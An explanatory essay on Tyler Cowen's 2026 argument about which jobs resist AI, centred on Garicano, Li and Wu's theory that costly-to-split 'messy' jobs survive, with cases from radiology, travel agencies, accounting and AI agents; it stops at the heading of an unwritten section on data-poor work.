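# Tyler Cowen on which jobs resist AI: messy, in-person and data-poor work

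## What Cowen claims, and the terms needed to judge it

Tyler Cowen (born 1962) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia, where he chairs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He has written the blog *Marginal Revolution* with the economist Alex Tabarrok since 2003. Cowen argued in columns, talks and interviews during 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that some kinds of work are safer than others. He mostly uses "AI" to mean large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that use these models to carry out multi-step tasks.

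Cowen's account suggests that three kinds of work are safer from AI: work that mixes many shifting tasks, work that requires someone to be there in person, and work that depends on knowledge nobody has recorded as data. Cowen credits the idea of the first kind, the messy job, to three other economists. He makes the case for in-person work himself. The idea that unrecorded knowledge protects a job is mostly an inference from what he writes about data.

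### Seven principles and three defences

Cowen (2026), in *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, a column of 24 May for the online publication The Free Press, gives this advice:

1. Look for messy jobs, which are hard to describe and have many components.
2. Be wary of working from home, because colleagues trust and notice the person who shows up.
3. Be proficient with AI tools, and keep up as they change.
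4. Work in the biomedical sector, where someone will have to test the drugs and devices that AI proposes.
5. Run experiments in other fields too, from battery designs to teaching methods.
6. Gather data that AI models have never had.
7. Get a hands-on job in the energy sector, since AI needs computing power and computing power needs energy.

Cowen's list rests on two kinds of reason. The first is shelter, meaning that AI cannot do the work, or does it badly without a person. The second is demand, meaning that AI produces so many ideas, and uses so much electricity, that employers will want more people to test the ideas and build the grid. The advice on messy jobs relies on shelter. The advice on biomedicine, experiments, data and energy relies mainly on demand, but also on the claim that robots cannot yet do the physical part. Shelter weakens as AI improves. Even if AI never improves again,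 demand may fall short because the boom could be smaller than Cowen expects.

Cowen's example of a messy job is one where someone sorts out a personnel problem one day, runs a fundraiser the next and then helps the marketing team with a campaign. Much of the value comes from ideas and performance on the spot. At the opposite end, a worker sits at a terminal and repeats the same action every day. Cowen credits the idea to *Messy Jobs*, a book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, had already given students the same advice in Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, which places all knowledge work on a spectrum of messiness that starts from a single defined task. Cowen repeated the advice in TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026), a July interview on a technology talk show.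 When a host asked whether an employee with no wish to found a company should look for a messier role, he answered "Absolutely" and spent the rest of his reply on learning to use the leading models.

Unlike his other arguments, Cowen's case for showing up doesn't depend on what AI can or cannot do. He argues in the column that managers can monitor people they see, trust them more and get a better sense of their talents. He also relies on a study of young workers that found remote work mattered more than AI in the industries where hiring had slowed. Cowen exempts himself, since he works from home a good deal in a job he calls very messy. So he seems to think that one defence can substitute for another and that a worker doesn't need all three.

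Cowen gives other reasons for needing people in *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana. He lists what people will still have to do: persuade, perform physical tasks, assume legal liability, deal with politics, inspire and motivate. Some of this work is physical, such as climbing onto roofs to install solar panels. Some is relational, such as caring for old people, who want a human touch even where machines help. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported for Fortune on a talk Cowen gave in New York in May. He noticed a similarity to the work of Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist who expects the relational side of work to grow scarce and valuable. Cowen told Lichtenberg that Imas is "right about many things." The physical, relational and organisational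 reasons can fail separately. For example, a cheap and capable robot would remove the physical reason but not a patient's wish for a human nurse.

*Seven ways to avoid losing your job to AI*, an excerpt on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, contains nearly all of his argument about data. AI depends on information about the world, and the more powerful it gets, the more it can infer from each new body of data. But most data have never gone into a model. Cowen's examples are corporate records, historical archives, referee reports on failed scientific papers and accounts of laboratory procedures. He therefore expects heavy investment in collecting such material, and new jobs for the collectors. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), which describes the New York talk, also lists data gathering as one of two big new job categories, along with experiments.

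That claim is about new jobs. Cowen does not go further in the column and say that existing work is safer because nobody has recorded how people do it. He comes closest in TBPN's *Tyler Cowen on Kevin Warsh, Clawdbot, precious metals, and AI & unemployment* (2026), an interview from the end of January. The host wondered whether knowledge of how an institution really makes decisions, which a mentor passes on over drinks and which never becomes text for a model to learn from, would stay important. Cowen replied that it "becomes much more important," and that people will hoard their secrets as a result. This supports the view that private knowledge gains value for someone who holds it and can withhold it, but it doesn't establish that whole occupations are safe because few records of them exist. Following Cowen's advice would also weaken any such protection, since documenting how a building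 site runs makes the work there less data-poor.

### The forecast and its limits

Lichtenberg reports that Cowen said in New York, "AI will not bring mass unemployment." Cowen had explained his economic reasoning to the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk on 24 February 2026. If AI works, he argued, the economy will produce more goods and services. Firms will have to sell them, at lower prices if necessary, and people will buy them with the income earned from making and selling them. Economists call this Say's law. Cowen acknowledges the classic exception, which he attributes to John Maynard Keynes: people may hoard currency instead of spending it. He finds this implausible in a world full of new things to buy. He also expects many new companies, whose projects will need people.

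Hellermark granted that a company may need some people to represent it in front of customers, but asked why it would still need its many back-office staff. Cowen answered that regulation is part of the reason and comparative advantage is most of it. Comparative advantage is the principle that each party gains by doing what it is relatively best at, even when another party is better at everything. Cowen said there will be so many new projects that people will have plenty to do, including experiments that will occupy "literally millions" of them, most without doctorates. This is a reasonable answer to whether there will be work, but it does not explain why back-office jobs would survive, and comparative advantage does not guarantee any minimum level of pay for the new work.

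The forecast also depends on how quickly AI is adopted. Cowen expects AI to lift American economic growth from about 2 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent, roughly the gain he credits to information technology between 1995 and 1998. He expects 40 to 50 per cent of the economy, including government, higher education, nonprofits and much of health care, to adjust slowly, even though he rates the technology highly. He told Hellermark that the revolution has already arrived in coding and that call centres will run with far fewer people in less than ten years. He also said that AI will probably solve many of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, if they have solutions, but that this won't do much for living standards until someone turns the results into products. In his view the bottleneck is how fast people and institutions take AI up, so a stronger model on its own would not refute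 him. He says he would change his mind if inefficient institutions rushed to integrate AI as hard as they could, which he considers logically possible but highly unlikely.

He hedges the advice in the column, promising better odds but "no absolute guarantees." On TBPN in January, he said he expected unemployment to be somewhat higher for a time as workers moved between sectors, but he rejected the forecast of 10 to 20 per cent that the host attributed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Asked whether students would bear more of the burden, he said they already were. But by July he was saying that AI did not seem to be destroying the job market for 18- to 24-year-olds.

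Cowen told Hellermark that AI will run some sectors with no people involved, "but not most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years," and that most sciences will still need real experiments for the same period. A graduate who starts work at 22 will be between 42 and 52 when that period ends, with much of a career left. Cowen's list of things only people can do also depends on the state of robotics, since he introduced it by observing that we do not have universal humanoid robots.

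Cowen thinks the most likely losers are well-paid professionals, such as the Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners who collected the right credentials and did what others asked of them. He expects people who take initiative and learn how AI agents work to gain, including immigrants and workers in poor countries. He illustrates the professionals' losses with a partner who has to move to Houston and work for an energy company. That person's income drops from $2 million a year to $350,000 in the Sana interview and from $1.4 million to $300,000 on EconTalk, a cut of about four-fifths in both cases. Cowen offers no data for these illustrations.

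Such labels are coarse, and "lawyer" is an example. Cowen also told Roberts that AI will lead to more lawyers, because governments will have to write new laws for it and won't let AI write them. The two statements are consistent only if we count partners and associates at private firms separately from lawyers in ministries.

### How the view has changed

In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen expected a small, highly educated minority who could work with intelligent machines to grow rich, while the large majority got by on low incomes and cheap goods. In Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen Thinks ChatGPT Will Change Your Job* (2024), he thought it was too early to know which groups AI would help or harm most. He guessed that it would first act as an equaliser, helping people who struggle to write an essay, and would later favour talented people with many ideas by rewarding what he called "hyped-up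 executive function." In his 2026 account, he still thinks the ability to direct machines will be well rewarded, and still expects more billionaires. But he now expects educated professionals to lose the most, while the poor gain from cheap or free services. Charisma, which he mentioned in 2024, has become a large part of his argument. He has acted on it by shifting two-thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, talks and mentoring. This shows he means it, though a tenured professor with a large following risks little by doing so.

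### A radiologist's tasks and a radiologist's job

Much of the argument depends on terms that people use loosely, such as *task* and *job*. A *task* is one piece of work, such as reading a chest scan. A *job* is the set of tasks that an employer hires one person to do together. A hospital radiologist, for example, reads scans, decides whether a patient needs another one, talks to the surgeon, carries out some procedures and is responsible for the report. The opening part of Garicano's July talk for Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, is headed "Tasks are not jobs" (*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

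In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Cowen a working definition of *automation* as the transfer of tasks from people to machines or algorithms. For example, a hospital has automated the reading of a chest scan if software reads it and no doctor looks at it. If the software marks a suspicious spot and a radiologist decides, the hospital hasn't automated that task, although the radiologist may well get through more scans in a day.

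*AI exposure* is a score for how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, or with what people already use it for. Radiologists would score high on any measure that gives image reading a large weight. The score doesn't forecast job loss, because it can be equally high whether AI will replace the people in an occupation or make them faster.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced radiologist, for example, may sense that a scan looks wrong before being able to name the reason. *Local knowledge* is knowledge of a particular workplace, such as which surgeon wants a phone call and which scanner leaves streaks on the image. It is easy to put into words, but people rarely write it down. Some of a radiologist's work is rich in data and some is poor in it. Hospitals archive scans with a written report attached to each, which is about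 as good a training record as any profession produces, but phone calls to surgeons usually leave no record.

### Three questions about any job

"Will AI take this job?" combines three questions with different answers: whether AI can do the task, whether the job survives, and whether the worker keeps their pay.

Knowing that AI can do a task tells us little about what will happen to the job. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, by the economist Noah Smith, describes a theory that radiologists still have work, even though AI can do most of the basic scan reading, because patients need the other parts of the job from the same person. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly says that AI is poised to take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

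Whether a job survives also depends on how many people still hold it. Suppose a department has ten radiologists who spend 60 per cent of their time reading scans, and software takes over all the reading. The job still exists, but the remaining work fills the time of only four people. All ten stay busy only if the department handles two and a half times as many cases. Cowen describes a similar case in consulting. Roberts suggested to him that clients pay for the chance to talk to real people about their organisation more than for the report. Cowen agreed, and added that the firms could provide this with perhaps a third of their current employees, so most of the jobs would go even though the messy, personal part of the work survived.

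Cowen applies the same reasoning to truck driving, about which he is more relaxed. He points out that drivers also load and unload cargo and deal with people along the route, so he expects change to come slowly. How many drivers that protects depends on whether each truck still needs its own person for the tasks other than driving, or one person at a depot can do them for twenty trucks.

Cowen and Acemoglu's most useful disagreement is about pay. Acemoglu argued that automation reduces the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, and that the evidence for this is very clear at the level of firms and sectors. He said automation can raise or lower real wages, depending on how many new tasks for people arrive alongside it, and he did not claim that it leads to unemployment. In his research with Pascual Restrepo on industrial robots, wages fell for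 workers in heavy manual tasks such as welding and painting. Cowen accepted this for "some tasks", but replied that the whole history since the Industrial Revolution links automation to prosperity, that American wages are high, and that the labour share, counting pay in company shares, has slipped only from 62 to 60 per cent.

Both can be right, because Cowen is talking about the average worker over a long period and Acemoglu about the people whose tasks were automated. Someone choosing a career is closer to the welder's position than to the average worker's. Cowen allows for this in his column, where he warns that workers who only use AI to write the same memo faster will not keep their jobs for long, "at least not at your current wage and working conditions." The partner who moves to Houston loses four-fifths of their income but isn't counted as unemployed.

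## Messy jobs: when tasks are costly to separate

Cowen's advice to look for a messy job depends on a theory of why one person does several tasks. Luis Garicano and two economists at the University of Hong Kong, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, explain the theory for general readers in *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, published in June 2026, and give it a formal model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026). They argue that employers pay for jobs and not for tasks, so the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how much it costs to take a task out of the job, as well as on whether AI can perform the task.

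The journalist Peter Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, traces the idea to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could contract with one another in the market. Coase answered that every market deal takes time and money to arrange, and that employing people directly can avoid much of this expense. Garicano and his co-authors apply his reasoning to individual jobs. They argue that one person diagnoses the patient, files the paperwork and reassures the family because three specialists, though each might do their part better, would have to keep one another informed, and this would cost more than the specialisation is worth. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had used the same reasoning in 1992 to explain why specialisation has limits. Garicano's extreme example is a historian who studies only 13 May 1775. The cost of coordinating with the specialists on 12 May and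 14 May would outweigh the benefit of knowing that one day so deeply.

If coordination costs keep tasks bundled in one job, AI can threaten that job by getting better at the tasks or by lowering those costs. Most public argument is about how good AI is at the tasks, but much of the case that messy jobs resist AI depends on coordination costs staying high.

### When a firm splits a job

Garicano and colleagues model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The worker can keep both tasks and use AI as an aid, or AI can do one task alone while the worker does the other. In a weak bundle, the employer loses little by separating the tasks, so AI takes over one of them, leaving the worker with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the employer cannot reassign either task on its own, so AI improves the work without replacing the worker.

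As an invented example, suppose an adviser at an insurance company works eight hours a day at $40 an hour, and AI could take over four of those hours at almost no cost, saving $160 a day. But those four hours are scattered through the day, so work passes between the adviser and the software thirty times, and each handoff takes ten minutes of the adviser's time. The handoffs take five hours in total and cost $200. The company would lose $40 a day by splitting the job, so it keeps the job whole and gives the adviser AI as an assistant. If each handoff took only four minutes, the handoffs would cost $80 and the company would gain $80 a day by splitting the job, and it would break even at eight minutes per handoff.

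The software is equally good at its task in both versions, so testing its ability would not help predict the outcome. Besides the time lost to handoffs, the adviser may make worse decisions about a claim after software has read the file for her. If those mistakes cost the company $100 a day, it should keep the job whole even with four-minute handoffs. Garicano said in *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, that separating a task can be worse than leaving the job alone, because context and spillovers between tasks are lost.

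Whether a split reduces employment depends on demand, as with the department of ten radiologists. With four-minute handoffs, the adviser needs six hours for what used to take eight, so four advisers stay fully employed only if the company sells a third more of the service. If wages are its only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by a quarter, and keeping all four fully employed requires customers to spend at least as much in total as before. Garicano and colleagues find a similar condition in their model, where splitting the job starts to replace workers once demand is inelastic enough, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls.

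Garicano told William Blair that demand for scans is probably very elastic, since people might have a full-body scan every month if it were cheap enough. But he cautioned that once a task needs almost no human input, demand has to grow enormously to keep the total amount of human work the same.

The model also predicts how revenue is divided. In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, Garicano writes that a worker in a strong bundle still sells the full service and keeps the larger share of the revenue, even though AI did part of the work. In a weak bundle, the worker sells only the tasks that AI doesn't do. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026), an article for human resources managers, reports another result from the three economists' research: productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, but workers who used to do the automated task then crowd into the remaining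 work and push down its price. Splitting jobs can therefore be best for output but worst for workers, and employers have a reason to look for ways to split jobs that are whole today.

### What makes separation costly

Garicano lists three conditions that strengthen a bundle: unpredictable demand, tasks that improve one another, and contributions that nobody can measure separately.

When demand is unpredictable, an employer cannot tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A company can send easy calls to software and hard calls to people only if it can tell them apart before they start. A call about a minor bug may uncover a much worse problem with the account. Wu spent time with a leading customer-service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had used a specialised AI model for two years. According to Silicon Continent, the firm still found people essential for recognising what customers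 left unsaid and for avoiding the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine part would mean switching often between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high."

The Hangzhou firm is good evidence for the mechanism, because the manager's stated reason for keeping the tasks together matches the theory's. But Garicano doesn't say how many agents the firm employed before and after, so we can't tell from this case how many jobs were protected by keeping the tasks together. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that some customer-service agents lose their jobs and some get rehired to do different ones.

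Doing one task can also help a worker do another better, which Garicano calls a production spillover. A banker who serves small businesses has to research a client's finances. AI can do that research well, but the banker needs to have absorbed it before meeting the client, and Owens quotes Garicano as saying that the analysis "cannot just be peeled off and done by somebody else." The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* compares a trial lawyer with a recruiter. A lawyer who let AI do all the preparation would struggle to cross-examine a witness or answer a judge, because good answers depend on knowing the case. A recruiter who stops reading every résumé can still interview candidates and negotiate offers just as well. AI can do a large part of both jobs, but the lawyer's tasks form a strong bundle and the recruiter's a weak one.

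Some tasks even interfere with each other. Supermarket cashiers usually scan the goods and take the payment. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment, cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment. The researchers rotated cashiers between the usual job and a redesigned one, and the results support the idea that automation lets workers specialise without coordinating with another worker. Separating a cashier's tasks can therefore be beneficial.

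Garicano's main example of a spillover is radiology. He argues that radiologists read a scan better if they have already talked to the patient and studied the medical history. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information about the case. Context improved their diagnoses. AI predictions did not improve them uniformly, partly because the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight. This supports the claim that context matters, but the radiologists received the context from someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that the person who reads the scan has to be the one who gathers it.

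The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the measurement problem, which is that when several people produce something jointly, it is hard to tell who contributed what. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, applies it to a policy adviser who uses AI to prepare a brief for a minister. Even if 80 per cent of the words come from AI, the adviser may contribute more by deleting a paragraph and inserting a sentence, because she knows which department will object. An employer who paid for the two contributions separately would not know what to pay for each. Somebody also has to take the blame if the brief goes wrong, and legal liability may determine who.

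These protections can weaken for different reasons. Faster switching between software and people would reduce the protection from unpredictable demand, even if customers stayed just as unpredictable. Better summaries would reduce some spillovers, though probably not the trial lawyer's, since she has to respond in seconds. Firms could ease the measurement problem by keeping detailed logs of what AI and people each did. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans shows in theory that AI can lead firms to regroup tasks without automating any of them, just by reducing the context lost between workers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) applies the same reasoning to freelancers.

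*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes another way a bundle can weaken. In its model, a firm may combine tasks into one job because an expensive expert would otherwise sit idle during handoffs. If AI does the expert part and leaves only checking, a less skilled, cheaper person can do the job. That person's waiting time costs less, so the firm has less reason to avoid the handoff. But AI can also favour broader jobs in the model, because it reduces the skill they require. The model explains what determines how broad jobs are, but it doesn't predict whether they will get broader or narrower.

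### Deciding what no contract settled

Garicano thinks his case is stronger than bundling alone suggests, because organisations also have to settle conflicts. In the firm he describes, marketing wants to buy advertisements, engineers want more computing, lawyers want more procedures and finance wants to spend less, so someone has to decide who loses.

Contracts cannot settle all of this in advance. A construction contract may require delivery in March without saying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called the authority to decide such matters *residual decision rights*. Silicon Continent treats this authority as an institutional role more than a cognitive task, and gives three requirements for holding it. The decider needs knowledge that colleagues share only with people they trust, because sharing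 it gives away bargaining power. The decider also has to bear consequences, such as dismissal or public blame. Finally, the people who lose have to accept the decision as legitimate, and Garicano thinks many meetings are held to secure that acceptance.

He also relies on Kenneth Arrow's argument that people cannot easily buy trust. A manager has a reputation with suppliers and colleagues who expect to deal with her again, and the firm can fire her if she fails. An AI agent has no such reputation and cannot be fired. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire such standing, but notes that company registries, professional licences and courts took centuries to develop for people.

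This is a good reason to expect that a person will make the decisions, but we can infer little from it about the jobs of everyone who works for that person. A site manager who settles the dispute over the wall may have software draw up the schedule, order the materials and write the reports that assistants used to write. The argument also holds only if people keep insisting on a human decision. If a site manager approves the software's recommendation every time, the software is in effect making the decisions, even though the manager still has formal authority.

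In his New Year's letter, Garicano described the head of engineering at a manufacturing plant, whose job combines authority with a strong bundle of tasks. She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them. She also negotiates with workers and superiors and finds the resources to carry out the plan. Garicano wrote in Silicon Continent that even if AI excelled at most of these tasks separately, it could not walk the factory floor and cajole a manager into redesigning a production process. Her unwritten knowledge of the plant matters too. The example is persuasive about her job, but she is one person at a plant Garicano knows well, and few people in a factory have a job like hers.

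### The autonomy threshold and three tiers of jobs

Strong bundles and decision rights both affect what Garicano calls the *autonomy threshold*, the level of ability at which AI can complete the work alone. AI helps the worker below this threshold and replaces the worker above it. In his talk for Markus' Academy, he compared the two cases to cruise control and a self-driving car. The threshold is higher for messier work, so the same model may replace a person in one job while only assisting a person in another.

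The threshold for automating a job depends on tolerance for errors, regulation and preferences, as well as on AI's ability. In his letter, Garicano pointed out that technology companies tolerate many errors in content moderation, while customers tolerate few in medical diagnosis. Monge gives the example of processing benefit claims. AI may be able to do the work, but the law still requires a public official to answer for each decision. A change in the law could therefore lower the threshold immediately, with no improvement in AI.

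Garicano expects people with simple tasks to become more productive and better paid as AI improves, until it reaches the threshold where it can work unsupervised and the price of their work collapses. If so, rising productivity and pay don't show that a job is safe. A junior customer-support agent who uses AI to draw on senior colleagues' knowledge may be at her most productive and best paid shortly before the company no longer needs her.

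Garicano, Li and Wu sort jobs into three tiers by how messy they are. The examples below come from Coy, and the expected effects and employment shares come from Garicano's Princeton talk.

| Tier | What the job consists of | Examples | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single, clean tasks whose results are easy to check | Coding a well-specified function; drafting a routine contract clause | AI soon works alone and the price collapses, unless demand, regulation or a preference for people protects the job; a few per cent of jobs |
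| 2 | Cognitive tasks tied to social and physical ones | Nurse; store manager; factory manager | AI assists and the job survives; most careers |
| 3 | Authority, initiative and relationships | Entrepreneur; senior manager; someone who rebuilds a firm around AI | People remain in charge; a double-digit share of work |

The tiers are easier to define than to apply. According to Owens, Garicano uses truck driving as his example of a clean job because other people load the truck and set the route. Cowen is less worried about truck drivers because he thinks they do much more than drive. They may have different kinds of driver in mind. A company with staffed depots at both ends has already separated the tasks, while a driver who delivers furniture to homes still does all of them. So a job's tier depends on how the work is organised, which an employer can change. Garicano said in the Princeton talk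 that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, though he expects the surviving ones to combine high cognitive and social skills.

### Travel agents, accountants and radiologists

Online booking took over searching for flights, comparing hotel rates and issuing tickets, which were easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job. Silicon Continent cites figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics showing that travel agent employment is now more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who stayed moved upmarket, charged planning fees and joined luxury networks. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano concludes that the remaining agents kept the strong part of the job after machines took the weak part.

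A reader of Silicon Continent objected that average pay would rise if the worst-paid agents left, even if nobody who stayed got a raise. The survivors might also have earned still more without online booking. The earnings figures cannot separate these possibilities. The employment figure is clearer. Travel agency work contained a strong bundle, but it supported fewer than four in ten of the peak number of agents. Research summarised by MIT finds the same pattern more widely. Automation that removed the less expert tasks in an occupation raised wages and reduced employment, while automation that removed the expert tasks did the reverse.

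Forecasters seem to have been wrong about accountants. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 per cent chance that machines would take over the work of accountants and auditors. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow by 5 per cent through 2034. It projects a 6 per cent fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Silicon Continent attributes the difference to how easily each job's tasks can be separated. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which are easy tasks to separate, while an accountant interprets tax law for a particular client and signs an audit that banks rely on.

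The two projections fit the theory, but they are forecasts, and the economists who make them may already assume that software will replace clerks. The two cases may also be linked, since Gans finds that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. An accountant who has software reconcile the ledger no longer needs a clerk to do it. If this is what is happening, the accountant's strong bundle does not protect the clerk, and counting only accountants makes the theory's implications for workers look better than they are.

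Radiologists are the best-known case. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Chicago Booth Review notes that he said it might take ten, and those ten years have now passed. The Atlantic reports that since 2016 the number of radiologists has grown by 17 per cent and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. It also counts more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology that American regulators have approved.

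Hinton was largely right about the technology. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists and classifies a scan in under a second. Garicano argued in his letter that the job involves much else, citing a small 2013 study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time looking at scans.

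That figure is weaker support than it seems. A reader of Works in Progress pointed out that radiologists in the study spent 36.4 per cent of their time interpreting images and only 17.8 per cent talking to colleagues. Nearly half their time went on other tasks, some of which software may also be able to do.

More importantly, radiology has hardly tested the theory yet, because the theory is about what happens when AI takes over a task, and most American radiologists still read the scans. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment on context, as calling the use of AI in American radiology "surprisingly low." The article attributes this to unclear workflows, liability concerns and economic models that don't support the technology. An ageing population has also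 raised demand, according to Chicago Booth Review. Radiologists' pay could have risen for these reasons even if their bundle were weak.

Rajpurkar and his co-author want to divide the work more sharply. In one model they propose, AI prepares the clinical context from the patient's records and the radiologist then interprets the case. This would separate the two tasks that Garicano thinks belong together. If diagnoses get worse in hospitals that adopt the model, that will be much better evidence for Garicano's argument than salaries and headcounts are. Diagnoses that stay as good would show that the spillover is not a reason to keep both tasks with one person.

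### Receptionists, and agents that take the whole job

Garicano often says that difficulty does not protect a job from AI, since chess is extremely hard and computers mastered it early. He made the point again on *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't in which the journalist Bethany McLean and the economist Luigi Zingales pressed him on where his framework fails. He told William Blair that what matters is whether a job is messy, not whether it is hard or complex.

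Coy reports Garicano's view that messiness protects a job only when the work is also cognitively difficult. A receptionist's day is unpredictable because every visitor wants something different, but Garicano admits that a kiosk may still take the job because the work is not cognitively demanding. Petrilli (2026) similarly says in *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling*, a review of the book, that AI can automate a whole bundle of routine tasks.

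A receptionist and a head of engineering may both have jobs that are costly to split. But a kiosk can do nearly everything the receptionist does, so an employer can automate that job without splitting it. The cost of separating tasks protects a worker only while the job includes something a machine can't do. A strong bundle of easy tasks may therefore disappear all at once, while a weak bundle would lose one task at a time.

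The most serious objection to the theory is that an AI agent that can carry out a whole project might do to the insurance adviser what a kiosk does to the receptionist. In the version of the example with ten-minute handoffs, splitting the job lost money when AI could do half of it. If AI can do seven of the eight hours, and the last hour comes in four blocks with a handoff before and after each, the eight handoffs cost about $53, against a saving of $280. If AI can do all eight hours, the company saves $320 and needs no handoffs. The job is therefore no longer safe once AI can do most of it, even though each handoff still takes ten minutes.

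Agents may also make handoffs easier. Coy observes that coordinating with an AI collaborator takes almost no effort, which would remove the reason Garicano, Li and Wu, following Coase, give for bundling tasks. Gans finds that standardised interfaces between tasks lead to abrupt reorganisation, whereas smooth technical progress changes the content of jobs gradually. An office could therefore look stable for years, then change within months of adopting a common system for passing work between people and agents.

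Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) make this possibility central to *The Economics of Intelligence*. Alex Imas, whose views on relational work Cowen praised, now directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded. The three distinguish competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding) from coordination (the ability of agents to work together). They think the visible transformation of the economy may come from coordination.

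Their reasoning partly supports the messy-jobs theory. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the working paper behind the essay, the researchers tested 100 people in six fields and found that a person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. AI lacks this variety, and in the model an all-AI company works best with only about seven copies. When AI surpasses every human expert at individual skills but still coordinates poorly, the best-paid people in the model are coordinators, who do badly on tests of individual skill. Once AI also learns to work in large teams, a single all-AI company might take over an entire market. This suggests that people who coordinate projects are safe for longer than specialists, but only until AI agents can coordinate well.

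It is hard to say how close agents are to that point because, as Imas notes, most benchmarks do not yet track coordination. A Financial Times column on an earlier generation of models reported that AI's success depended less on how intellectually challenging a task was than on how long it took a person and how messy the workflow was. The best models then could not do the whole job of an executive assistant, a travel agent or a bookkeeping clerk. They lost track of multiple streams of information and struggled when goals were unclear or kept changing. The finding that messiness predicts failure supports Garicano, but the list of jobs supports him less, since he considers bookkeeping clerks to have a weak bundle. The limits of those models are also a poor guide to what agents can do now.

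Evidence from 2026 on how employers organise work is mixed. The firm in Hangzhou still kept routine and delicate calls together after two years with a specialised model. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, finds that technical work increasingly appears in the same posting as coordination, documentation and compliance, as one would expect if employers were bundling more kinds of work into each job. But phrases about coordination are among the most formulaic in job advertisements, and the researchers warn that their results are not evidence of redesigned jobs. Neither source tests whether an agent could now run a long project with unclear goals from start to finish.

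Garicano's main reply is that office work varies too much for AI companies to train agents to do it. When William Blair's analyst asked what investors should look for, Garicano dismissed the companies' talk of training models for "computer use". He said that what office workers do changes every ten minutes and that the training needed to understand each messy job would be enormous. He thinks "you're not going to get there." This reply is strong if a developer has to train an agent separately for each job, but much weaker if a general agent can learn a workplace as a new employee does, by reading the files, asking questions and accepting corrections.

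He also expects implementation to be slow. With Paul Heaton of the RAND Corporation, he studied American police departments that adopted crime-mapping technology in the 1990s and 2000s. As Owens recounts, departments that merely installed the computers saw no improvement in crime rates or the number of crimes they cleared. Gains came only where departments also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders accountable for results. If AI is similar, old organisations will take years to benefit from it, and employees will have time to adapt.

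New companies can avoid much of this delay, as an example in Garicano's own letter shows. Maor Shlomo built Base44, an AI-powered app builder, with about $15,000 of his own money and no employees, using Claude to write 90 per cent of the code for its user interface. Within six months it had more than 250,000 users, and the software company Wix bought it for $80 million. Shlomo had no marketing department to take tasks away from. A job whose tasks are hard to separate inside an existing firm has little protection if a competitor can start without that job.

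Garicano can still argue that authority protects some jobs, since even a project run by agents needs someone to answer for it. That protects the person in charge, as it protected Shlomo, but not the people who used to do the work. He concedes much of the objection in their case. In the Princeton talk, he said that the real threat to workers is unbundling, and that if coordination costs fall, AI will take more of the tasks and leave jobs so reduced that many more people could do them for less money.

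## Data-poor work: what AI cannot learn from existing records

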